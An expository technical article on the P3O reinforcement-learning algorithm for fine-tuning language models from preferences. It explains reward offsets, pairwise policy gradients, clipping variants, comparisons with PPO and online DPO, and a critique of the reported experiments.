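# Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O): reinforcement learning from reward differences

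## Why rewards learned from comparisons have no fixed zero

Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for fine-tuning language models on human preferences. The model writes two responses to each prompt, a scoring model rates both, and the training update depends on the difference between the two scores. Wu, Zhu and colleagues at UC Berkeley published it in September 2023 in a paper of the same name. Two unrelated algorithms were already called P3O, one from Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola (2019), in *P3O*, and one from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

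Labellers pick the response they prefer, and a model learns to assign scores that reproduce those choices. The choices provide information about how far apart the scores of two responses to the same prompt should be, but not about where zero is, just as you can't work out anyone's actual height from a list of height differences within a family. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the dominant algorithm for this kind of training when Wu and colleagues proposed P3O, uses each score individually, so an arbitrary zero can affect its updates.

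### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used them to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate responses that contractors had written, which produced the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

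Next came the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking counts as one comparison, which makes 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. People disagree about such things (the training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time), so the usual approach treats a preference as a matter of probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x is

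P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, which is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) when y₁ wins the comparison. The loss is small when the reward model gives the winner a much higher reward than the loser.

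In the last stage the language model itself learns from the reward model's scores. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy and write it π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_SFT).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

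### PPO, DPO and the choice of what counts as an action

Before PPO was used on chatbots, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where an agent takes many actions in a row. When PPO is applied to language, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. PPO raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest.

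"Better than expected" requires an expectation. PPO gets it from a value function V(s), also called the critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come from state s. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, counts them, this brings the number of models in play to four: the policy, the reward model, the frozen SFT model and the critic, itself a large language model that has to be trained alongside the policy. At each token t the critic's prediction misses by

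d_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

the reward received plus the next prediction, minus the previous prediction. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these errors from token t onward and gives less weight to later ones:

A_t = d_t + γλ d_{t+1} + (γλ)² d_{t+2} + …

The sum A_t is the advantage, which PPO uses to evaluate the token. A discount γ below 1 would make distant rewards count for less, but Lambert notes that virtually all RLHF code sets γ to 1, since the reward scores the whole response and there is no principled reason to discount some of its tokens. The parameter λ controls how much PPO relies on the critic. At λ = 0 the advantage uses only the critic's next prediction, and at λ = 1 it uses the actual reward instead. λ is typically set to 0.95, the value that *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) lists along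 with γ = 1.

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, so the policy drifts away from the older copy, π_old, that wrote them. The importance ratio ρ, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, corrects for the drift. To stop ρ from running off, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

with ε often at 0.2. Once the policy has made a good token 20% more likely, or a bad one 20% less likely, the gradient for that token drops to zero. A token that has moved the wrong way still receives its full correction. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint at all.

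Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, dispenses with the critic, and with the separate reward model too. The KL-penalised objective has a known exact solution, π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is very hard to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss yields a loss on the policy itself, for a comparison that y₁ won:

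−log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π_SFT(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_SFT(y₂|x))).

In its original form DPO minimises this loss over a fixed set of human comparisons, with no sampling from the policy during training.

DPO also differs from PPO in treating the whole response as one action, and P3O does the same. In this setting, called a contextual bandit, the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets one reward, and then the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues also describe their training environment as a bandit, but they apply the KL penalty at every token and train a critic, so their PPO mixes the bandit and token-level views. Treating each token as an action could assign credit more precisely, since a response can contain one bad sentence among good ones. But the reward model's score arrives only once, at the end. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of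 RLHF with PPO*, take the score from the reward model's output at the end-of-text token and ignore its output at every other token. How credit is spread over the earlier tokens then depends heavily on the critic.

### Equivalent rewards

Wu and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt: r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + δ(x) for every prompt x and response y. The reward offset δ(x) can be any function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards have the same Bradley-Terry loss on every comparison, because

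r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + δ(x) − r(x, y₂) − δ(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The same holds for the Plackett-Luce loss, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses. So no amount of preference data can favour r over r′. Training still produces one particular reward function, and which one depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the network's starting weights.

Rafailov and colleagues had given the same definition in May 2023, four months before the P3O paper, and described the ambiguity as well known. Ouyang and colleagues had used a special case of it in 2022. Their loss does not change when all rewards shift by the same amount, so they added a constant to the reward model that made the contractors' demonstrations score 0 on average.

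An example with invented scores illustrates the problem with comparing rewards across prompts. Suppose prompt A is a question about how to boil an egg, prompt B is a request for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and the offset is 0 for A and 3 for B.

| Prompt | Response | Reward r | Equivalent reward r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (egg) | better | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A (egg) | worse | 1.0 | 1.0 |
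| B (proof) | better | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| B (proof) | worse | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The gaps within the two prompts are 1 and 2 under both reward functions, so both functions predict the same preferences, 73% and 88%. Under r, both egg recipes score above both proofs. Under r′, the better proof scores highest, and the worse proof scores above the worse recipe. The labellers never compared a recipe with a proof, so their choices are no evidence for either ordering.

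### How an offset gets into PPO's update

Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant if it makes the same update to the policy under any two equivalent rewards, given the same prompts and responses. They state in Theorem 2 that P3O and DPO are invariant and that PPO is not, "given the same initialization of V".

In the simplest case, the response is one token and λ = 0, so the advantage is r(x, y) − V(x). Adding an offset δ(x) to the reward leaves the advantage unchanged only if V(x) also rises by δ(x). A critic initialized the same way under both rewards starts with the same V(x), so the offset initially changes the advantage. If V(x) is 1 and the response scores 0.5, the advantage is −0.5 and PPO makes the response less likely. With an offset of 2, the advantage is +1.5 and PPO makes the same response more likely.

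For longer responses the offset enters only at the last token, where the score arrives, and so appears only in the last of the critic's errors. GAE carries that error back toward the start and multiplies it by λγ at each step. With the critic held fixed, the advantage of a token k steps from the end therefore shifts by

(λγ)^k δ(x).

Wu and colleagues print a larger exponent, T − t + 1 for token t, repeating an indexing slip in the GAE formula of Schulman and colleagues, but the argument holds with either exponent. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, the final token's advantage changes by the full offset, and that of a token 20 steps earlier changes by about 0.36 of it. In the data that Huang and colleagues used, the median preferred summary is 32 tokens long, so the advantage of the first token in such a summary would change by about a fifth of the offset. Since δ(x) can be any number, a suitable offset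 can give any one of these advantages any value, positive or negative, which changes the policy gradient.

### How far the result reaches

The offset does not change which policy is optimal. Adding δ(x) to the reward adds the average of δ(x) to the KL-penalised objective, and that average is the same for every policy. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. The offset can still change how training reaches that policy and how noisy the training is.

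Part of the effect also averages out. Lambert explains that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, and the same is true of adding one. At λ = γ = 1, the offset shifts the advantage estimate of every token in every response to a prompt by the same δ(x). This adds noise to the gradient but does not bias it, at least before accounting for clipping and repeated steps on old samples. When λ is below 1, the cancellation is incomplete because the shift grows toward the end of a response and so depends on how soon the response ends. Until the critic adjusts, a positive offset favours tokens that end the response sooner, and a negative one favours tokens that prolong it.

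The theorem's main limit is its assumption about the critic. PPO trains V to predict rewards that include the offset. If V has learned the offset, every prediction for prompt x is higher by δ(x). With γ = 1, the error at each token before the last contains +δ(x) from the next prediction and −δ(x) from the previous one. At the last token, +δ(x) comes from the reward and −δ(x) from the prediction. These terms cancel, so PPO's update is the same as it would have been without the offset. Learning the offset is an ordinary task for a critic, since expected reward already varies with the difficulty of the prompt.

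The harm therefore comes from the period before the critic has learned the offset, and from any error that remains afterwards. There is some evidence that the early period matters. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* describes a policy that could already do its task, but whose critic needed a few iterations before its value estimates were good enough to avoid "detrimental policy gradients". That observation applies to critics in general, and the paper did not test different offsets. Rafailov and colleagues also warn that the gradient can have high variance without a prompt-level correction, and that a learned value function can be hard to optimise. The remaining error is harder to judge, because the critic has to infer δ(x) from the text of each new prompt. This should be easy if the offset follows a simple pattern, but may be impossible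 if it is close to random.

The theorem's assumption of identical starting points does not always hold in practice. Ouyang and colleagues start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which became the standard choice, according to the 2025 version of Lambert's textbook. If the reward model's last layer adds a constant to every score, the copy adds the same constant to every prediction, and the two cancel from the first step. An offset that varies by prompt is less certain to carry over, because the reward model learned to score finished responses and the critic has to judge unfinished ones. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model outputs −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the last. In the same version of the textbook, Lambert notes that other teams start the critic from the SFT model with a randomly initialised output layer. Such a critic initially has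 no information about the offset, as the theorem assumes.

Centring the rewards by subtracting their average is simpler, but it removes only an offset that all prompts share. In the example of the egg and the proof, the four scores average 0.5 under r and 2.0 under r′. After centring, the better egg recipe goes from +1.5 to 0 and the worse one from +0.5 to −1, although the raw scores for prompt A have not changed. If the offset had been 3 for both prompts, the average would have risen by 3 and the centred scores would not have changed. The constant that Ouyang and colleagues added has the same limitation. Removing δ(x), which can differ between prompts, requires comparing responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that some earlier work subtracts the score of a human-written response to the same prompt, which contains the same offset. P3O uses a second response from the policy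 instead.

The theorem is also narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract, which attributes PPO's lack of invariance to "the need to calibrate the reward scale". This may refer to offsets that differ widely between prompts, which stretch the range of rewards in a batch. Multiplying the reward, however, changes the Bradley-Terry loss. If every reward doubles, a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, and the predicted preference rises from 73% to 88%. Comparisons therefore determine the reward's scale but not its zero. In the KL-penalised objective, doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Using reward differences does not prevent this, because the differences double too.

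## How P3O computes an update

Wu and colleagues show that an update built from the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt equals the ordinary policy gradient when averaged over many pairs.

### The pairwise policy gradient

The derivation is easiest for a single prompt, with π(y) short for π(y|x). The policy's average reward is the sum of r(y)π(y) over all possible responses, and its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

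∇E[r(y)] = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y).

The gradient of the expected reward is the sum of r(y)∇π(y) over every possible response y, which is too large to compute directly. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), the sum equals the average of r(y)∇log π(y) over responses sampled from the policy, which is the plain policy gradient. A step along ∇log π(y) makes y more likely. The reward scales this step, so adding a constant to every reward changes the step for each sampled response.

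The next step is to subtract a baseline b from every reward. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradients ∇π(y) sum to 0, and the subtraction leaves the total unchanged. The usual baseline is the policy's own average reward, which PPO trains its value function to predict. P3O instead writes the average out as a sum over a second response y₂:

Σ_{y₁} r(y₁) ∇π(y₁) − Σ_{y₁,y₂} r(y₂) π(y₂) ∇π(y₁).

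Multiplying the sum on the left by Σ_{y₂} π(y₂), which is 1, lets the two sums merge:

Σ_{y₁,y₂} (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) π(y₂) ∇π(y₁) = E[(r₁ − r₂) ∇log π(y₁)],

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two responses drawn independently from the policy. The rewards now appear only as a difference, but each pair adjusts only y₁. Since both responses come from the same policy, swapping their labels gives an equally valid formula, E[(r₂ − r₁) ∇log π(y₂)]. The average of the two is the pairwise policy gradient:

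E[(r₁ − r₂)(∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂))] / 2.

For each pair of responses, the update makes the one with the higher reward more likely and the other less likely, weighted by half the difference in their rewards. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in the higher-reward response gets the same weight, whether or not it contributed to the reward. But if both responses open with the same tokens, the gradients for those tokens cancel exactly, and the update begins at the first token where the responses differ.

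Before P3O, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2020) used a pairwise policy gradient for ranking in *Reinforcement Learning to Rank with Pairwise Policy Gradient*. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and present clipping and the KL penalty as their additions for language generation. Leave-one-out baselines, which compare each response with the average of the others, also reduce to this formula when there are two responses.

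The second response's reward is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average reward. Suppose the average is 0 and the two responses score 1.2 and 0.4. Both are above average, so PPO with a perfect critic would make both more likely, while P3O makes the second one less likely. Such errors cancel over many pairs, but they add noise. If the size of a response's gradient is unrelated to its reward, P3O's gradient estimate has roughly twice the variance of one that uses the exact average reward on the same two responses. PPO has only a learned prediction of that average, which can be wrong in the same direction for many updates in a row. Wu and colleagues argue that P3O is more stable because it doesn't use such a prediction.

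### Reused samples and the two kinds of clipping

Like PPO, P3O can go on training on responses that an older copy of the policy, π_old, wrote. Each response then needs an importance ratio, ρ₁ = π(y₁)/π_old(y₁) for one and ρ₂ = π(y₂)/π_old(y₂) for the other. Both draws came from the old policy, so the correction is the product of the two ratios. Theorem 1 of the paper is the resulting formula, with y₁ and y₂ now sampled from π_old:

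E[(r₁ − r₂) ρ₁ρ₂ (∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂))] / 2.

Averaging this over prompts gives the full policy gradient. On a fresh batch both ratios are 1, so the formula is the same as before.

Wu and colleagues give two ways of clipping it. P3O-V1 clips the two responses separately and treats each much as PPO treats a token. For y₁ the objective is

min(A₁ρ₁, A₁ clip(ρ₁, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)), with A₁ = sg((r₁ − r₂)ρ₂).

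The stop-gradient operator sg treats its argument as a constant during differentiation. The objective for y₂ has the same form with the labels swapped, and V1 maximises half the sum of the two objectives. The better response stops receiving a gradient once its ratio rises above 1 + ε, and the worse one stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε.

P3O-V2 clips the pair jointly. It follows the log-ratio between the two responses, ℓ = log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)), and maximises

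min(Wℓ, W clip(ℓ, ℓ_old − ε, ℓ_old + ε)), with W = sg((r₁ − r₂)ρ₁ρ₂),

where ℓ_old is the same log-ratio under π_old. If y₁ is better, the gradient for both responses stops once ℓ rises above ℓ_old + ε. If y₂ is better, it stops once ℓ falls below ℓ_old − ε. The change in ℓ equals log(ρ₁/ρ₂), so V2 limits how far the responses move relative to each other and puts no limit on how far they move together.

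The two versions can therefore treat the same pair differently. The table shows three cases with ε = 0.2, where y₁ is the better response.

| ρ₁ | ρ₂ | Change in ℓ | P3O-V1 | P3O-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.85 | +0.30 | still raises y₁ and lowers y₂ | stops both |
| 1.50 | 1.40 | +0.07 | stops raising y₁, still lowers y₂ | still raises y₁ and lowers y₂ |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.25 | still raises y₁, stops lowering y₂ | stops both |

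At the same ε, V2 limits the separation between the responses more tightly than V1 does. V1 stops both ratios only once ρ₁ has reached 1.2 and ρ₂ has reached 0.8, by which point ℓ has changed by about 0.41, twice what V2 allows.

The paper's printed equations place the minimum outside the average over pairs, although its invariance proof applies the minimum to individual pairs, as PPO does to individual tokens. The V2 objective also lacks the factor of one half in Theorem 1, so its unclipped gradient is twice as large as V1's.

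### One round of training

Each round of P3O's pseudocode begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates two responses to each prompt, the reward model scores both, and P3O subtracts a KL penalty from each score. It then updates the policy using the gradient of either version of the clipped objective. (The pseudocode calls this step gradient descent, but both objectives are meant to be maximised.) P3O doesn't train a value function or use GAE, so it needs three models instead of PPO's four.

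The pseudocode prints the penalty as β KL(π ‖ π_SFT), but that can't be meant literally. The KL divergence for a prompt is an average over all responses, so it would be the same for y₁ and y₂ and would vanish from the difference like any other offset. The policy would then train with no penalty at all. Earlier in the paper Wu and colleagues give the form that works, which uses the log-ratio of the individual response:

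r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)).

The penalty is larger for a response that has become much more likely than it was under the SFT model. Because the penalised reward depends on the policy's probabilities, it adds a term to the gradient, but this term averages to zero, so the derivation still holds when penalised rewards replace r₁ and r₂.

Suppose the reward model scores two responses, y₁ and y₂, at 1.2 and 0.4, their log-ratios to the SFT model are 2.0 and 1.0, and β is 0.1. Subtracting β times each log-ratio gives penalised rewards of 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The difference is 0.7, and half of it, 0.35, is the weight on ∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂). Adding 5 to both scores raises the penalised rewards to 6.0 and 5.3 but leaves the weight at 0.35.

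Suppose also that ℓ_old is −1.5, so the better response was only 22% as likely as the worse one when the policy generated them. Under V2 with ε = 0.2, this pair's gradient becomes zero once ℓ rises above −1.3, when the better response is 27% as likely as the worse one. Any further change has to come from other pairs or later rounds.

### Why offsets cannot affect P3O or online DPO

P3O makes the same update under any two equivalent rewards. In both versions, the reward appears only in r₁ − r₂, or in r₂ − r₁ for the second half of V1, and equivalent rewards give the same difference. The rest of each objective, including the KL penalties, uses only probabilities under the current policy, π_old and the SFT model, none of which depends on the reward. Because the update is the same, the next round starts from the same policy and, with the same random draws, produces the same responses and the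 same update. By induction, the whole training run is the same, with no early period in which a critic has to learn the offset.

This holds only if the rewards go into the difference unaltered. Dividing all rewards by their standard deviation across the batch would make the difference depend on the offset again, because offsets that vary by prompt change the standard deviation. In the earlier example of the egg recipes and the proofs, the rewards of the two recipes differ by 1 under both reward functions, but after this division they would differ by 0.78 under r and 1.07 under r′. Clipping rewards at fixed limits causes a similar problem. Wu and colleagues list reward scaling and clipping among the choices that affect PPO's stability, and present P3O as a way to avoid needing such normalisation.

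DPO in its original form uses no reward model, so there is no offset to remove. Wu and colleagues built an online version for their comparison. The policy writes two new responses, the reward model scores them, and a random draw labels y₁ as preferred with probability σ(r₁ − r₂) and y₂ otherwise. The labelled pairs go into a buffer, and the policy trains on them with the usual DPO loss. The rewards affect only the labels, whose probabilities depend only on the reward difference, so online DPO is also invariant to the offset. To reduce noise, a variant in the paper averages over both possible labels, weighted by their probabilities, instead of drawing one at random, and it is invariant for the same reason.

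### The same direction with a different weight

For a pair in which y₁ has the preferred label, a step that lowers the DPO loss moves the policy along

β σ(−h) (∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)),

where h = β log(π(y₁)/π_SFT(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_SFT(y₂)). (Wu and colleagues print an extra factor of one half.) The direction is the same as P3O's. The weight comes from the policy's own log-ratios and shrinks as the policy comes to favour y₁ more strongly than the SFT model did. Once the label is fixed, the reward gap has no further influence: a response that won by 0.1 gets the same weight as one that won by 10. In P3O the weight grows in proportion to the gap.

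Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why online DPO reached high rewards in their experiments but moved further from the SFT model. They argue that policy-gradient methods such as PPO and P3O are meant to increase the KL-penalised reward at every step. DPO moves toward the optimal policy under a different measure of distance, so its intermediate policies may not have the highest reward possible for their KL divergence. They call this a hypothesis, and none of their experiments tests it separately. A direct test would change only the weight in online DPO. The guarantee they claim for P3O, that each update improves the policy, also applies to the exact gradient with small enough steps, whereas real training uses noisy estimates and clipping.

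The contrast is less sharp than it first appears, because P3O's weight also contains the policy's log-ratios, through the KL penalty. With G for the raw reward gap r₁ − r₂, P3O's weight on a fresh pair is (G − h)/2. Averaging the DPO gradient over the two possible labels gives a weight of

β(σ(G) − σ(h)).

Both methods therefore compare G with h, and both stop changing the policy when the two are equal for every pair, which is the condition for the optimal policy. They respond differently to large gaps. In the worked example, G is 0.8 and h is 0.1, so the weights are 0.35 for P3O and 0.0165 for online DPO. Raising G to 8 multiplies P3O's weight by about 11, to 3.95, but multiplies online DPO's by less than 3, to about 0.047, because σ(G) cannot exceed 1. So online DPO does take the reward into account on average, but its weight changes little as an already large gap grows. This limits the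 damage when the reward model wrongly gives a response an extreme score, an advantage the hypothesis leaves out.

### Importance ratios of whole responses

Because P3O treats a whole response as one action, small policy changes can greatly alter the weight of a reused sample. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes in those probabilities compound. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering evaluation, P3O's responses averaged 80 tokens. If every token in an 80-token response becomes 1% more likely, the response's importance ratio is 1.01⁸⁰, or about 2.2. If the same happens to both responses in a pair, the product ρ₁ρ₂ is about 4.9, so the pair counts almost five times as much as it did when it was sampled. For 400-token responses, the product would be nearly 2,900. If every token became 1% less likely instead, a pair of 80-token responses would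 count for only a fifth of its original weight.

Clipping does not reliably prevent this. When both responses become more likely by the same factor, ℓ does not change, so V2 does not clip and the full weight of 4.9 applies. V1 would stop raising the probability of the better response but keep lowering that of the worse one with the same inflated weight. If one response becomes more likely and the other less likely, the ratios largely offset each other. For example, +1% per token for one response and −1% for the other give a product of about 0.99.

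When clipping takes effect, it is much tighter than in PPO at the same ε. With ε = 0.2, PPO lets each token of a good response become 20% more likely before its gradient stops. V1 stops raising the probability of an 80-token response once the whole response is 20% more likely, an average increase of only 0.23% per token. Longer responses reach the limit after even smaller per-token changes, so the same ε restricts each token of an essay more than each token of a one-line answer.

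In the equations of the September 2023 paper, neither the product ρ₁ρ₂ in V2 nor the other response's ratio in V1 has an upper bound. The team's blog post on P3O describes clipping the importance ratio as well as the update, but gives no formula for clipping the ratio. The paper appeared at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling with a new subtitle, *Language Model Alignment with Comparative RL*, according to the reference list of *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025).

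Bounding the ratios would make the gradient less noisy but would also bias it, because Theorem 1 is exact only with the full product. Taking only one gradient step on each batch avoids the problem, because every ratio is then 1, but it requires new responses for every step. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a policy-gradient method that can learn from another policy's responses without importance ratios.

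## Results against PPO and online DPO

Wu and colleagues compared P3O with PPO, online DPO and the SFT model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users' questions.

### Models, data and tuning

For summarisation, Wu and colleagues trained a policy with 6 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. For question-answering, they trained two policies from the Pythia family of open models, with 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, a collection of human preferences between assistant responses. The reward model for each task was a version of GPT-J, another open model with 6 billion parameters. Every 500 gradient steps, they measured the policy's average reward and KL divergence on 200 test prompts for TL;DR and 280 for HH.

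Two choices in the experiments favoured PPO. First, the paper tuned the learning rate only for PPO, trying five values from 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and keeping the one with the best KL-reward frontier. P3O and online DPO used the same rate. Second, PPO had twice the batch size. It generates one response per prompt while the other two methods generate two, so all three saw the same number of responses, but PPO saw twice as many prompts. The paper describes no search over PPO's other settings, such as the weight β on the KL penalty or those for training the critic.

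### Why the paper plots reward against KL divergence

A high reward can mean that the policy has learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by putting a large reward model in the place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels, and then used PPO to train policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

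d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the GPT-4 win rates of DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit.

Wu and colleagues judge each algorithm by its KL-reward frontier, citing Gao and colleagues as their reason. One algorithm beats another if it reaches a higher reward at the same KL divergence, or the same reward at a lower KL divergence. However, the frontiers show the proxy reward, which comes from the same reward model used to train the policy. Two findings from Gao and colleagues show why this matters.

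Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. For the gold score, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. An algorithm can therefore have a better frontier of proxy score against KL divergence without producing better responses.

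They also warn against using KL divergence to compare how far different algorithms have optimised, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, needed far less KL divergence than PPO to improve the gold score. But when they compared the two at equal proxy scores, PPO's gold score peaked higher.

How much a saving in KL divergence is worth also depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the true gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

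√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend. While K is the smaller term, an algorithm that uses KL divergence more efficiently can gain more true reward. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested this with best-of-n and with a direct reweighting of the starting policy, so the law may look different for PPO or P3O. The P3O paper has no gold score, and so no way to tell on which side of the limit its policies ended up.

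### The frontiers

On TL;DR, P3O-V2 had the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence of the three methods. Online DPO learned faster, but its KL divergence was 25% higher than P3O-V2's at the same reward. P3O-V1 reached a slightly higher reward than V2 but had a worse trade-off, so Wu and colleagues left it out of the plot.

"Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization" compares P3O-V1 with PPO and P3O-V2 with online DPO on HH, at both policy sizes. It reports that P3O had the better frontier in all four comparisons, with a reward 0.1 to 0.3 higher, and calls this gain substantial. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means a labeller would prefer the higher-reward response 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.3 means 57%. This is a modest difference for a single pair of responses, but it would still be worth having if it were consistent.

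The paper's text mentions no repeated runs or error bars. Reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed, so without repeated runs we can't tell how much of a gap of 0.1 is due to chance. It is somewhat reassuring that the results favour P3O across two policy sizes and two datasets, since chance alone would be unlikely to favour it every time.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Wu and colleagues then compared responses from the different policies directly, on HH only and with V2 as the sole version of P3O. From each training run they took the checkpoint with the highest reward. The paper gives these averages:

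| Policy | Reward | KL divergence per response | KL divergence per token | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O-V2 | −0.302 | 9.83 | 0.12 | 80.46 |
| Online DPO | −0.298 | 12.01 | 0.14 | 88.84 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.02 | 0.06 | 109.03 |
| SFT | −1.195 | 0 | 0 | 112.70 |

Since the reward has no fixed zero, only the gaps between rows are meaningful, provided that all four averages cover the same prompts.

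GPT-4 preferred P3O's response to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons and to the SFT model's in 69.3%. These figures are close to what the reward gaps predict. P3O's average reward is 0.311 above PPO's, which corresponds to a preference of 58% under the Bradley-Terry model, and 0.893 above the SFT model's, which corresponds to 71%. (This is only a rough check, because the preference for an average gap is not the same as the average preference.)

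Online DPO's average reward was almost identical to P3O's, and it won 49.5% of comparisons by reward, but GPT-4 preferred it in only 45.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest that its higher KL divergence had damaged the quality of its responses. That would fit over-optimisation, but the sample may be too small to show it. The paper doesn't report how many prompts GPT-4 judged. If it was the 280 used for the frontiers, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, which would put 45.4% within the margin of a tie and 57.0% just outside it. Distinguishing 45.4% from 50% with 95% confidence would take about 450 prompts.

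Choosing checkpoints by reward also leaves the policies at different distances from the SFT model. P3O's KL divergence per response is 40% higher than PPO's. The gap grows to about 90% per token because P3O's responses are shorter. Some of P3O's lead over PPO may therefore come from moving further from the SFT model.

We can roughly estimate that share from the table. Wu and colleagues found that a straight line fits the TL;DR frontiers well. If the same held on HH, P3O would have had a reward of about −0.56 at PPO's KL divergence of 7.02, only 0.06 above PPO, and the predicted win rate would fall from 58% to 51%. If reward instead grew with the square root of KL divergence, P3O's reward would have been about −0.44, which predicts a win rate of 54%. P3O stays ahead under both assumptions, but by less than the headline figure. But PPO's checkpoint was the best of its run, so under these settings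 PPO never reached P3O's reward at any KL divergence. Different tuning, such as a smaller β or longer training, might have allowed it to.

The same calculation favors P3O more in the comparison with online DPO. At P3O's KL divergence of 9.83, online DPO would have been 0.16 behind assuming a linear relationship with KL divergence, and 0.08 behind assuming a square-root relationship. About half of online DPO's extra KL divergence per response comes from its longer responses and the rest from a larger shift per token.

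### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4 received a user's query and two responses in random order, wrote a one-sentence comparison and then named the more helpful response. In about 3% of cases it found that neither response dealt with the query, and Wu and colleagues don't say how those cases count toward the win rates. They did no human evaluation and rely on earlier findings, including those of Rafailov and colleagues, that people agree with GPT-4 about as often as they agree with one another.

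The judge's instruction covered only helpfulness, although HH also contains preferences about harmlessness. A policy that answered dangerous requests more readily could have benefited from this. Length bias is less of a concern because P3O's responses were the shortest of the four, so a preference for long answers would have put it at a disadvantage.

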